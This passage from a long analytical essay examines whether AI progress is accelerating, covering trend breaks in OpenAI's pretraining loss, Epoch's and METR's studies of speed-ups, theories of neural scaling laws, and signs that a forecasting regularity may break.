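The latest of the three breaks is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by 0.156 afterwards, about seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. OpenAI says its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of 0.76. A drop from there to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

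The number seven is less certain than the change itself. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's figure varies from about four to ten depending on how the trend is fitted. thezvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord thinks the shape of the curve might be an artifact of measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges its held-out data set is small. Others worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If each token in the newer system covers more text, each is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. That would have hidden some real progress before 2026 and made the earlier line too flat. It would not explain the steep fall afterwards, because the tokenizer changed almost two years before the break.

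### Epoch's test of eight curves

Forecasters can easily see a break in a trend where there is none. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* first checked whether two joined lines fit METR's data better than one. A commenter pointed out that they always will, because the second line adds adjustable parameters. As with the broken neural scaling law, a fairer test is how well the curve predicts data it wasn't fitted to.

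Epoch AI ran this test in April 2026 on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to each. In the table, $y$ is the score, $t$ is time in years since the first model, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
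|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | constant, or one change |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | rises at a speed that depends on $p$ |
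| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | becomes infinite at $t = t_0$ |

Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon first, so an exponential curve on that scale means that the horizon's doubling time keeps shrinking.

Epoch imitated a forecaster by fitting each curve only to early models and measuring its errors on later ones. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024. Epoch then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this until no data remained. Epoch had chosen in advance to rank the curves by their average error over the six months after each cutoff.

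The choice of models could also distort the result. For instance, if each release counts equally, more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways, including using only record-setting models and estimating a best score for every day. It also checked whether removing a single model, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve ranked first. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

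Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, compared with a single line from 2023 onwards. The reasoning split predicted best across these three measures. Reasoning models started above the older models' line and improved roughly two to three times as fast. But on each measure alone, several of the accelerating curves did about as well. Epoch could conclude that progress had sped up, but not exactly how fast it was growing or whether it would keep speeding up.

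A forecaster therefore faces the same difficulty as with $L_1$ and $L_2$. The reasoning split predicts a straight line as long as companies keep building the current kind of reasoning model, while the hyperbolic curve predicts that the score will grow without limit as a specific date approaches.

The winning curve also relied on hindsight. A forecaster could not have fitted a line to reasoning models before any existed, or placed the boundary correctly without knowing which change in methods would matter. Epoch acknowledges that the boundary isn't clean. Over the same few months, developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, let models use more compute while answering, and trained them to write out their reasoning, so the test supports a break around that time but doesn't isolate its cause.

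The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers.

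This is weak evidence that the 2024 break depended on what companies were aiming at, because the WeirdML results cover only about one year before the first reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. The other three measures agree with each other, but they cover similar skills and many of the same models, so they are not three independent confirmations that AI in general has sped up.

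### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Seven months after Epoch's study, METR tried to find the cause of a more recent change at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of access to internal data. Its staff reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment's figures.

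The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR estimates that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI helping with the research. It is confident that training compute did not start to grow faster. In terms of the earlier equation, $g_C$ stayed the same and $g_M$ rose. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

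Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help from AI this would imply. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Overall progress is $g_C + g_M$. If it doubles while $g_C$ stays the same, the new rate of improvement in methods, compared with the old one, must be

$$\frac{2(g_C + g_M) - g_C}{g_M} = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_M}$$

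If compute and methods used to contribute equally, methods must now be improving three times as fast as before. If methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, they must be improving 2.5 times as fast. Since AI may not be responsible for all of the change, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by experimental compute. With the same compute, doubling the rate then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster discovery uses up the easiest improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

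The agreement between ten and twelve is not strong support. The square-root rule is a convenient assumption, and people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. The calculation also assumes that AI assistance caused the acceleration. If some new method made progress easier, much less extra labour would explain the same scores.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates three factors: how much research labour AI supplies, how much useful research effort that labour produces, and how much progress a given amount of effort produces. He thinks part of the recent speed-up came from the third, because reinforcement learning made progress easier. He argues that anyone who accepts that progress has become faster but doubts that AI supplied the labour has to conclude that each unit of effort now achieves more than it used to.

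### One speed-up per company

nostalgebraist thinks that METR's finding may be the 2024 break again, at a different company. When the highest ECI scores began to rise faster in 2024, the change was confined to OpenAI. nostalgebraist finds no such change in Anthropic's scores at that time. Anthropic's own slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and this is visible in Epoch's public index without any internal models.

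The line through the highest scores follows whichever company is ahead, so it can join pieces of different companies' curves. In an invented example, Company A improves by 6 points a year until year 1 and by 12 points a year after that. Company B improves by 8 points a year until year 2 and by 16 points a year after that.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Highest score | Gain since the year before |
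|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 117 | 120 | – |
| 1 | 126 | 125 | 126 | 6 |
| 2 | 138 | 133 | 138 | 12 |
| 3 | 150 | 149 | 150 | 12 |
| 4 | 162 | 165 | 165 | 15 |
| 5 | 174 | 181 | 181 | 16 |

Each company doubled its pace of progress once, possibly by adopting the same method at different times. Progress in the highest scores across companies sped up twice and ended up 2.7 times as fast as at the start. A forecaster who looked only at those scores might expect a third acceleration, but there may be no company left to adopt the method.

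nostalgebraist suggests that the method was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic simply came to it later than OpenAI. In 2024, nobody explained OpenAI's acceleration by AI doing research, because the agents of that time were not good enough. If that speed-up did not need help from AI, a very similar one at Anthropic may not have needed it either.

This account would also explain why METR's estimate dropped to 1.4 when it included every developer. The earlier period, from March 2024, already contained OpenAI's faster progress, so the comparison started from a higher rate. In the table, company B doubles its pace, but the highest score rises only about 1.3 times as fast after year 3 as in the two years before. METR suggests the gap could also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'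 models.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone in METR's data are compatible with a single jump, in which Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived at a higher level but the pace was the same before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue along the steeper line.

dprkay tried a compromise, with a jump when Mythos arrived and a change of slope as well. It matched the data quite well with a slope only 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 if the change began ten weeks later. dprkay also lists reasons why the pace might have changed without much help from AI. Two of the eleven researchers whom METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. The error bars are also wide enough that the break might be partly noise.

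A jump raises every later score by the same amount, while a steeper slope adds more each year, so they call for different forecasts. Reinforcement learning could produce something in between. When developers use very little of their compute on it, they can increase that amount many times over without increasing the total. If it starts at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year, it reaches 10% after one year and would take up all of it after two. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued along these lines that the faster growth of the time horizon might be a one-time effect, which would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year. By November 2026 the doubling time had become even shorter, so METR's figures did not yet show such a ceiling, if there is one.

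METR allows that other causes helped start the acceleration in late 2025, so its main disagreement with nostalgebraist is about why the acceleration has lasted. OpenAI's progress after 2024 gives nostalgebraist an argument, because it stayed on the steeper line when agents could do little research. On the public evidence, the late arrival of reinforcement learning is a serious alternative to METR's explanation. METR also saw evidence it could not publish, and it says Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

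### The break in OpenAI's loss

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it cannot explain the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains the fall by work that OpenAI had put off. It is widely believed that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026, close to the break in METR's plot, it had a new model with the internal name Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. gw thinks that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the improvements that people had found in the meantime, and then used computing power that it had not been able to put to good use. The five or six months between Spud and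 GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for another large run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three or four months.

gw offers this as the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly right. It accounts both for the flat years and for the steady gains that, as thezvi notes, began with GPT-5.3. If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the slope since February, because a company can catch up on delayed work only once.

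Anthropic's loss partly supports this account. Kaplan published the company's curve on 4 December 2026, and Techkoll reports METR's reading of it. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The flat years therefore look like a problem particular to OpenAI. But if both companies sped up in 2026, delays at one of them can't be the whole explanation. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so the sizes of the two changes aren't directly comparable.

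The capability indexes complicate this picture. If AI assistance had made all of OpenAI's research several times faster in early 2026, we would expect its scores to rise faster too, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a break at that time. Three METR researchers suggested a possible reason in a short note on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use long sequences of output tokens, and improving that skill can raise scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from this skill before 2026 and more from pretraining since then. Total progress could then stay steady while the two sources changed pace, and a forecaster who saw only the total would miss both changes.

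### Data that could settle the dispute

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for a version of OpenAI's plot with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the recent models lie on the same curve as the older ones, the improvement came from larger training runs. If they lie below it, methods improved. A single drop below the old curve in early 2026, followed by movement along a new one, would fit gw's account. Drops at shorter and shorter intervals would suggest that research was speeding up, though they would not show whether AI was the reason.

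OpenAI could also report the loss on other kinds of text. Its held-out data come from its own codebase, so training on a larger share of code could lower this loss more than the loss on novels or medical papers. A break in the trend that appeared only in code would reflect a change in the company's priorities.

Anthropic could measure $g_M$ directly with an experiment like Patel and Han's. It would train small models with its recipes from October 2024, 2025 and 2026, using the same compute for each, and compare the first year's gain with the second's. Unlike AECI, this comparison would not depend on benchmarks that the newest models have nearly exhausted. Small runs can miss improvements that only work at a large scale, so Anthropic would have to repeat at least a few runs with bigger models.

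None of this would show who or what produced the better recipes. To show that, Anthropic would need a record of when someone first proposed each improvement, when the company adopted it, and how much of the work an AI system did. If many of the ideas dated from before late 2025, that would favour a catch-up. If a growing share of recent ideas depended on AI, that would favour METR's explanation. Evidence from other companies would help too. A company that adopts large-scale reinforcement learning should speed up once if nostalgebraist is right, even if its researchers hardly use AI. METR's explanation implies that growth in OpenAI's capability scores should speed up a second time as its agents become useful for research.

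In the most direct test, following Woodward, a company would randomly assign research teams to use either its newest models or models from a year earlier, give them the same compute, and compare what they discovered. This would be expensive, and it would probably understate the effect of AI because teams in one company learn from each other's results. But it would measure AI's contribution by changing which models the teams use, which a plot against release dates cannot do. For now, the evidence that METR saw but could not describe publicly includes its estimates of algorithmic progress, which outsiders would most need to know.

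## Whether an unexplained regularity can warrant a prediction

Better records could show what changed the pace of progress at OpenAI or Anthropic, but they would not explain why loss falls with compute along a power law in the first place. One could argue that without such an explanation nobody is entitled to extend the curve:

1. A prediction about a new case needs a reason to think that the conditions behind the regularity still hold there.
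2. Only an explanation of the regularity states what those conditions are.
3. Nobody has an explanation of scaling fits or of the time-horizon trend.

Even Nguyen, who trusts these regularities only in closely related settings, accepts discovering empirical regularities as a proper basis for prediction, alongside deduction from a theory. He does not go as far as the preceding argument, which implies that predictions outside the fitted range have no support.

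### Finding conditions without an explanation

Someone making a prediction needs a reason to think its conditions still hold, but doesn't need to be able to list them. A baker who uses the same flour, oven and timing as yesterday can expect the same loaf even if she knows nothing about yeast, because she has probably kept the conditions the same, whatever they are. A developer who reuses a training recipe can reason the same way. This reasoning only covers what stays the same, so it gives the baker no reason to expect success with a loaf a thousand times bigger. Nor does it cover a larger training run, which changes the compute by definition.

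Experiments can find the conditions under which a regularity holds, even when no one can explain it. Robert Boyle published his gas law in 1662, after compressing air to about four times atmospheric pressure. Henri Victor Regnault measured how real gases depart from the law in the 1840s, but there was no theory of these departures until Johannes van der Waals explained them in 1873. However, Regnault had to test his gases at the pressures in question, and a developer can't do the same for a training run she can't yet afford.

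Facts about a particular case can also help support a prediction, even if they fall well short of a theory. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gives an example in which a language model saw the first 20% of a small training run and forecast its loss at eight later points. Its average error was 0.58 when it had only the curve, and 0.045 when it also had the run's settings and some facts about the program. This is only one run, but it fits Norton's view that licensing facts, rather than the shape of a curve, justify a projection.

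### Predictions made in advance

The best evidence against the argument is the record of successful predictions from unexplained laws, such as Kepler's. In 1629 Kepler predicted that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631, and Pierre Gassendi saw it happen from Paris that day.

Scaling fits also have a track record. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues reported some trends that spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. The best-known advance prediction is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The company predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code by fitting a power law with a floor to models trained by the same method with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and the actual loss was very close to it.

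OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the programming exercises in the HumanEval test. OpenAI sorted most of the exercises into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

A researcher who fits a curve after a run can choose the formula, decide how to count parameters and leave out awkward results. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how loss falls with size in Pythia, a family of open language models. Six models gave a clean power law with an exponent of 0.083. The seventh and largest did not fit, so they left it out and said so. A forecaster who had relied on the six smaller models would have been wrong about the seventh.

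Someone who commits to a number before the run has none of these freedoms. If her prediction succeeds, that is evidence for the whole procedure, including her judgement that the new run is similar enough to the old ones. A good fit found after the run shows only that some curve of the chosen type passes near the points. Published successes still call for some caution, because companies have little reason to announce failed forecasts.

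Even a series of successful predictions can end without warning. In 1772 the astronomer Johann Bode popularised a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance:

$$r = 0.4 + 0.3 \times 2^n$$

For $n = 6$ the rule gives 19.6, and in 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus, at 19.2. For $n = 3$ it gives 2.8, where there was no known planet, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found the dwarf planet Ceres at that distance. But for $n = 7$ it gives 38.8, and Neptune, discovered in 1846, is at 30.1.

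By 1801 Bode's rule and Kepler's laws had both yielded successful predictions, but Kepler's laws had passed more varied tests. Astronomers had known since the seventeenth century that Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, also holds for the moons of Jupiter. Bode's rule had succeeded only on one short series of numbers.

### Newer forecasts and their errors

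Scaling fits have predicted less well in recent tests than in the GPT-4 example. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the standard three-term formula to smaller runs and compared its predictions with the results of larger ones. It concludes that the formula is "not a great predictive model", with errors that increased with the gap in compute between the smaller and larger runs. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports considerably more accurate extrapolations from a formula that lets several quantities, such as model size and data, vary together. Neither paper tested a true advance prediction, since the researchers already had the larger runs.

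Some of the growth in error follows from arithmetic. Lourie and colleagues work out how a mistake in one small run affects the forecast for a large one. Suppose a developer fits a straight line on logarithmic axes to runs at $C = 1$, 10, 100 and 1,000. If she measures the loss of the largest run 1% too high, her forecast will be about 1.6% too high at $C = 1{,}000{,}000$ and about 2.5% too high at $C = 10^9$.

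Success at predicting average loss also doesn't carry over to predicting rare failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used 44 prompts to forecast the highest probability, over all the prompts in a deployment, that a model would start its reply with a word from a forbidden list. For all eleven models, the forecasts were too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

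### A power law from skills

Scaling has been partly explained. No theory of it is generally accepted, but several can derive a power law from simpler assumptions.

Michaud and colleagues assume that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers or recalling a certain fact. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first. They also assume that these frequencies follow a power law, much as word frequencies do. The $k$-th most useful skill then matters for a fraction of tokens

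$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose that the average loss on a token is $E$ if the network has the skill it needs and $u$ if it does not. A network with the first $n$ skills has a loss of

$$L_n = E + (u - E)\sum_{k>n} p_k$$

The sum is the share of tokens that call for a skill the network has not learned. When $n$ is large, an integral gives nearly the same value:

$$\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha} \qquad\text{so}\qquad L_n - E \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

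Excess loss is therefore a power law in the number of skills learned, $n$. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the parameter count $N$, and excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a skill has to appear a fixed number of times in training before a network learns it. Skill $n$ appears about $D\,p_n$ times in $D$ examples, so the number of skills learned grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and excess loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, doubling the parameters cuts excess loss by 24%, and doubling the data cuts it by 18%.

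They tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies they set to follow a power law. In each subtask, the network had to say whether three particular digits of a 100-digit binary string contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, but at different points, so the average loss fell smoothly and roughly as the theory predicts. The theory is therefore consistent with both sudden abilities and a smooth loss curve.

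The evidence from real language models is much weaker. Pythia's exponent of 0.083 implies that skill frequencies fall with a slope of −1.083 on logarithmic axes. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens, grouped those that would push the smallest model's parameters in similar directions during training, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes gave a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the theory, but it would also have agreed with any exponent from 0.04 to 0.44. Predictions of most tokens also improved gradually as models grew, and the researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that skills are separate.

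*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) applies the theory to AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. It finds that the frequencies of positions in Connect Four and Pentago follow a power law, so the theory's main assumption about the data seems reasonable for those games.

### Theories without a power law in the data

Other experiments show that loss can follow a power law even when the data don't contain one. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small networks to predict random walks on a graph with about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. Neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss still followed one as it fell. Power laws fit the loss with about 7 times less squared error than exponential curves when model size varied, and 24 times less when the amount of data varied.

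This does not refute the skills theory for text, because different causes can produce curves of the same shape. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained networks on simpler and simpler imitations of natural language. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the language became simpler, so at least that exponent depends on the data. The exponent for the amount of data stayed at about 0.5.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, attribute the effect of model size on loss to interference between features. A network of width $m$ stores each feature of its data as a direction in an $m$-dimensional space. It has many more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap and the features interfere with each other. When many directions are spread as evenly as possible, their average squared overlap is about $1/m$, and the excess loss falls roughly in proportion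 to $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies. In four families of language models with up to about 70 billion parameters, the fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) looks for the cause in the softmax, a step that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. When the correct probabilities are sharply peaked, learning slows down as the network approaches them. In toy models, this slowdown made loss fall as a power law with an exponent of 1/3, even though the data contained no power law. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) goes further and proposes that changes in data and network design affect only the coefficients of scaling laws, not their exponents.

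### Predicting the exponent from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, reach a different conclusion about data. They predict the exponent from two properties of a text. The first is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as more of the preceding tokens are known. After $n$ tokens, the remaining reducible uncertainty is proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$. The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. They approximate this decay as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the distance between the tokens.

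A model can learn from a correlation only if it stands out from random noise, and with $D$ training tokens the noise is proportional to $D^{-1/2}$. The longest useful distance $n^*$ is therefore where the two are equal:

$$(n^*)^{-\beta} \propto D^{-1/2} \qquad\text{so}\qquad n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its excess loss is the uncertainty that remains there:

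$$L - E \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141. Both exponents were consistent with the learning curves of models trained on those texts, and Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust any number to fit the curves. They did have to estimate $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models, because counting long sequences directly is not feasible, but several kinds of model gave similar values.

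The disagreement changes the estimate of how much data a developer needs to halve the excess loss. An exponent of 1/3 means she needs 8 times as much, 0.185 means about 42 times, and 0.141 means about 137 times. Both theories could be right about different cases, because Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited only by data, while the softmax mechanism concerns how slowly training itself proceeds.

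Simon and colleagues regard this work as progress, but think no framework can yet predict exponents reliably across realistic settings. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, caution that exponents can change with how researchers prepare the data, and that even the power-law form may be an artifact of fits that allow too few alternatives. Barkeshli and colleagues similarly find that the standard formula often fits much worse than other methods. The power law that theorists are trying to explain may therefore be only approximately right.

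### Where the theories imply a break

The theories disagree about why the law holds, so they also imply different places where it should fail.

| Theory | Source of the power law | Where the law should change or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, from Michaud and colleagues | Each new skill is useful less often | The list of skills ends, or new training data change how often each skill is useful |
| Crowding, from Liu and colleagues | Features overlap less in wider networks | Developers add depth instead of width, probably above about 70 billion parameters |
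| Useful distance, from Cagnetta and colleagues | More data reveal correlations over longer distances | The useful distance reaches the most text the model can read at once, or correlations fade at a new rate |
| Softmax, from *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* | Learning slows near sharply peaked probabilities | The correct probabilities are not sharply peaked |

A break of this kind could be invisible beforehand. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, study what happens if the list of features a model can learn is finite. If the skills in Michaud's theory end at number $R$, the loss for $n \le R$ is

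$$L_n = E + K\,(n^{-\alpha} - R^{-\alpha})$$

where $K$ is a constant. Since $R^{-\alpha}$ is also a constant, the runs lie on a perfect power law, but with a floor lower than $E$. A developer would fit that false floor and expect the loss to keep falling towards it. When the network learned the last skill, the loss would stop at $E$. In Zhao and Ren's smoother version, where chance decides which features appear in the training data, the curve ends gradually. In neither version would early runs show her where the end is, and nobody has measured $R$ for language.

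Cagnetta and colleagues' theory is more useful here because it links a possible break to something measurable. In WikiText, correlations fade at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at another rate beyond it. Their models had only enough data to use correlations within the first range. If the theory is right, the exponent should change once a model has enough data to use longer distances, and researchers could estimate the new exponent from the text before training that model. The theory has not been tested on models close in scale to the largest current ones, which can read more than 100,000 tokens at once.

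### Mechanisms behind the time-horizon trend

Explanations of METR's trend are at a much earlier stage. One idea is that a long task is a chain of steps, and that a model has the same small chance $h$ of failing at each. Its chance of completing $t$ steps is $(1-h)^t$, which falls to one half at

$$t_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-h)} \approx \frac{0.69}{h}$$

A model that fails 2% of steps has a horizon of about 34 steps, and one that fails 1% has a horizon of about 69. Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the horizon. If the failure rate is a power law in the amount of relevant training data, and developers multiply that data by the same factor every year, the horizon grows exponentially. On this account, growth should slow when developers can't keep multiplying the data, and it should be slower in fields where relevant data are scarce.

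Toby Ord found that a constant failure rate fits METR's data reasonably well. However, it implies that the 80% horizon is about 3 times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found it to be 4 to 6 times shorter. It also implies that a 30-minute task is much harder than a 3-minute one, but Nguyen and Fithian found them almost equally hard. Allowing some tasks to have harder steps than others might remove these conflicts, but it adds another assumption.

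A different idea is that developers fix the most common types of failure in the previous model before each release. Suppose each type is 10% rarer than the one before it, and developers fix seven types per release. The remaining failure rate then falls to $0.9^7$, or 48%, of its previous value, and the horizon roughly doubles with every release. Progress would speed up if developers fixed failures faster or if each fix prevented more types of failure.

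This result depends heavily on how quickly the failure types become rarer. If the total rate of unfixed failures instead fell as a power of the number of fixes, with an exponent of 0.4, going from 70 fixes to 77 would lengthen the horizon by only 4%. To keep doubling the horizon, developers would have to fix many more types each time. A company could check which pattern fits better by counting the failures of each type in several successive models.

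Both mechanisms have much less support than the theories of loss. Their assumptions produce exponential growth, which was already known. Cagnetta and colleagues measured properties of a text and calculated an exponent from them that could have turned out wrong. The work on METR's trend does not yet include a comparable test.

### How far partial explanation and testing can go

A developer can use the theories of loss to anticipate failures without knowing which theory is right. If her next model is trained on the same mix of data and grows in width as well as depth, and she knows that its useful distance is still well below its limit, she has avoided several of the failures that the theories imply. But the theories may not cover every possible failure, and she cannot check whether the model will run out of skills to learn, which is one of the failures they do imply.

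Varied tests provide another kind of support. She can use her runs at $C = 1$, 10 and 100 to predict the result at 1,000 before looking at it, then repeat the test with other tokenizers, network designs and mixes of data. Suppose she makes 20 such tenfold forecasts and finds no break. If the next step is like those 20, and each had the same independent chance of a break, she can say with 95% confidence that the chance is below about 14%.

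That is useful for a run at $C = 10{,}000$, but a forecast for $C = 10^9$ covers six tenfold steps. A 14% chance of a break at each step would mean about a 59% chance of at least one break. Even after 100 successful tests, the limit on the chance of a break over six steps would be about 16%. These calculations also assume that the larger steps are like the smaller ones. Small runs cannot show this, though an explanation of the regularity might.

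A more complete theory would also reduce the number of tests a developer needs. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, adapt a method from physics to work out which changes to a network still matter as the amount of data grows. A developer who knew this could skip testing the rest. So far, their results apply only to a simplified class of networks trained on data with a power law.

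The lack of an explanation is not a good reason to doubt a prediction about a training run ten times larger than the last, if the recipe is familiar and has passed varied tests. It is a much better reason when the run is a million times larger, because the developer would need a well-tested theory to justify confidence in one curve. GPT-4's forecast succeeded over a factor of 10,000, so long extrapolations can work, but one published success is too little evidence to estimate how often they do.

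Forecasters of the time horizon cannot build a track record so quickly. Developers can run 20 small training experiments in parallel, but there is only one history of model releases, and a forecast for next year takes a year to check.

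## Signs that a regularity is about to break

A forecaster who doesn't want to wait a year to find out that her forecast is wrong can look for warning signs, which appear while the old curve still fits, or test the newest data for a change in slope or level. It is easy to mistake such a change for a warning, but by the time a plot shows a new, steeper line, the break is usually months old. A good warning sign appears before most breaks and rarely at other times. For most proposed signs, there is little evidence on either point.

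### Changes in what a trend depends on

The most obvious sign is a change in a condition that the regularity needs, such as the training method. Epoch AI reports that since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. People inside the company that developed the new method had a reason to doubt that the old trend would continue, but outsiders learned of the method only when they saw its first results, too late to use it as a warning.

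A method can also change without breaking a regularity. In 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a model trained on human ratings of its answers, but the time-horizon trend didn't bend until about two years later. A change can also affect one regularity but not another. According to Techkoll's summary of Kaplan's comments, large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability scores a great deal but hardly changed pretraining loss.

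Developers' goals are another such condition. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses as part of a proposal that companies agree on limits. As Kaplan describes it, no company would go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Companies currently have no reason to make a model's loss look worse than it is, but a limit would give them one, and doing so could be easy. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could be extremely capable.

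Companies could also respond to a limit honestly, by working harder on everything except pretraining. Lorica notes that Anthropic has raised this concern. Ivanov used 19 reasoning models with public parameters to estimate how fast capability can rise in this way. He fitted their ECI scores to the base model's loss and the release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the 13.3 points a year of the best open models. He doubts that the figure would apply to leading companies under a limit, and it could well be higher there, since they would have more reason to look for other improvements. If companies agreed on a limit, a forecaster should stop relying on the old relation between loss and capability without waiting for data.

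Sometimes a trend depends on an input that cannot keep growing. dprkay points to OpenAI's spending on AI assistance for its own researchers. Spending at the 90th percentile reached $7,500 per researcher per day in mid-August 2026, after doubling in about five weeks. Another year at that pace would bring it to roughly $8 million per researcher per day. Even if the real cost is a tenth of the list price, dprkay sees room for only a few more doublings. From this kind of arithmetic, a forecaster can tell that a trend must bend and roughly estimate the latest date, but the bend can come much earlier.

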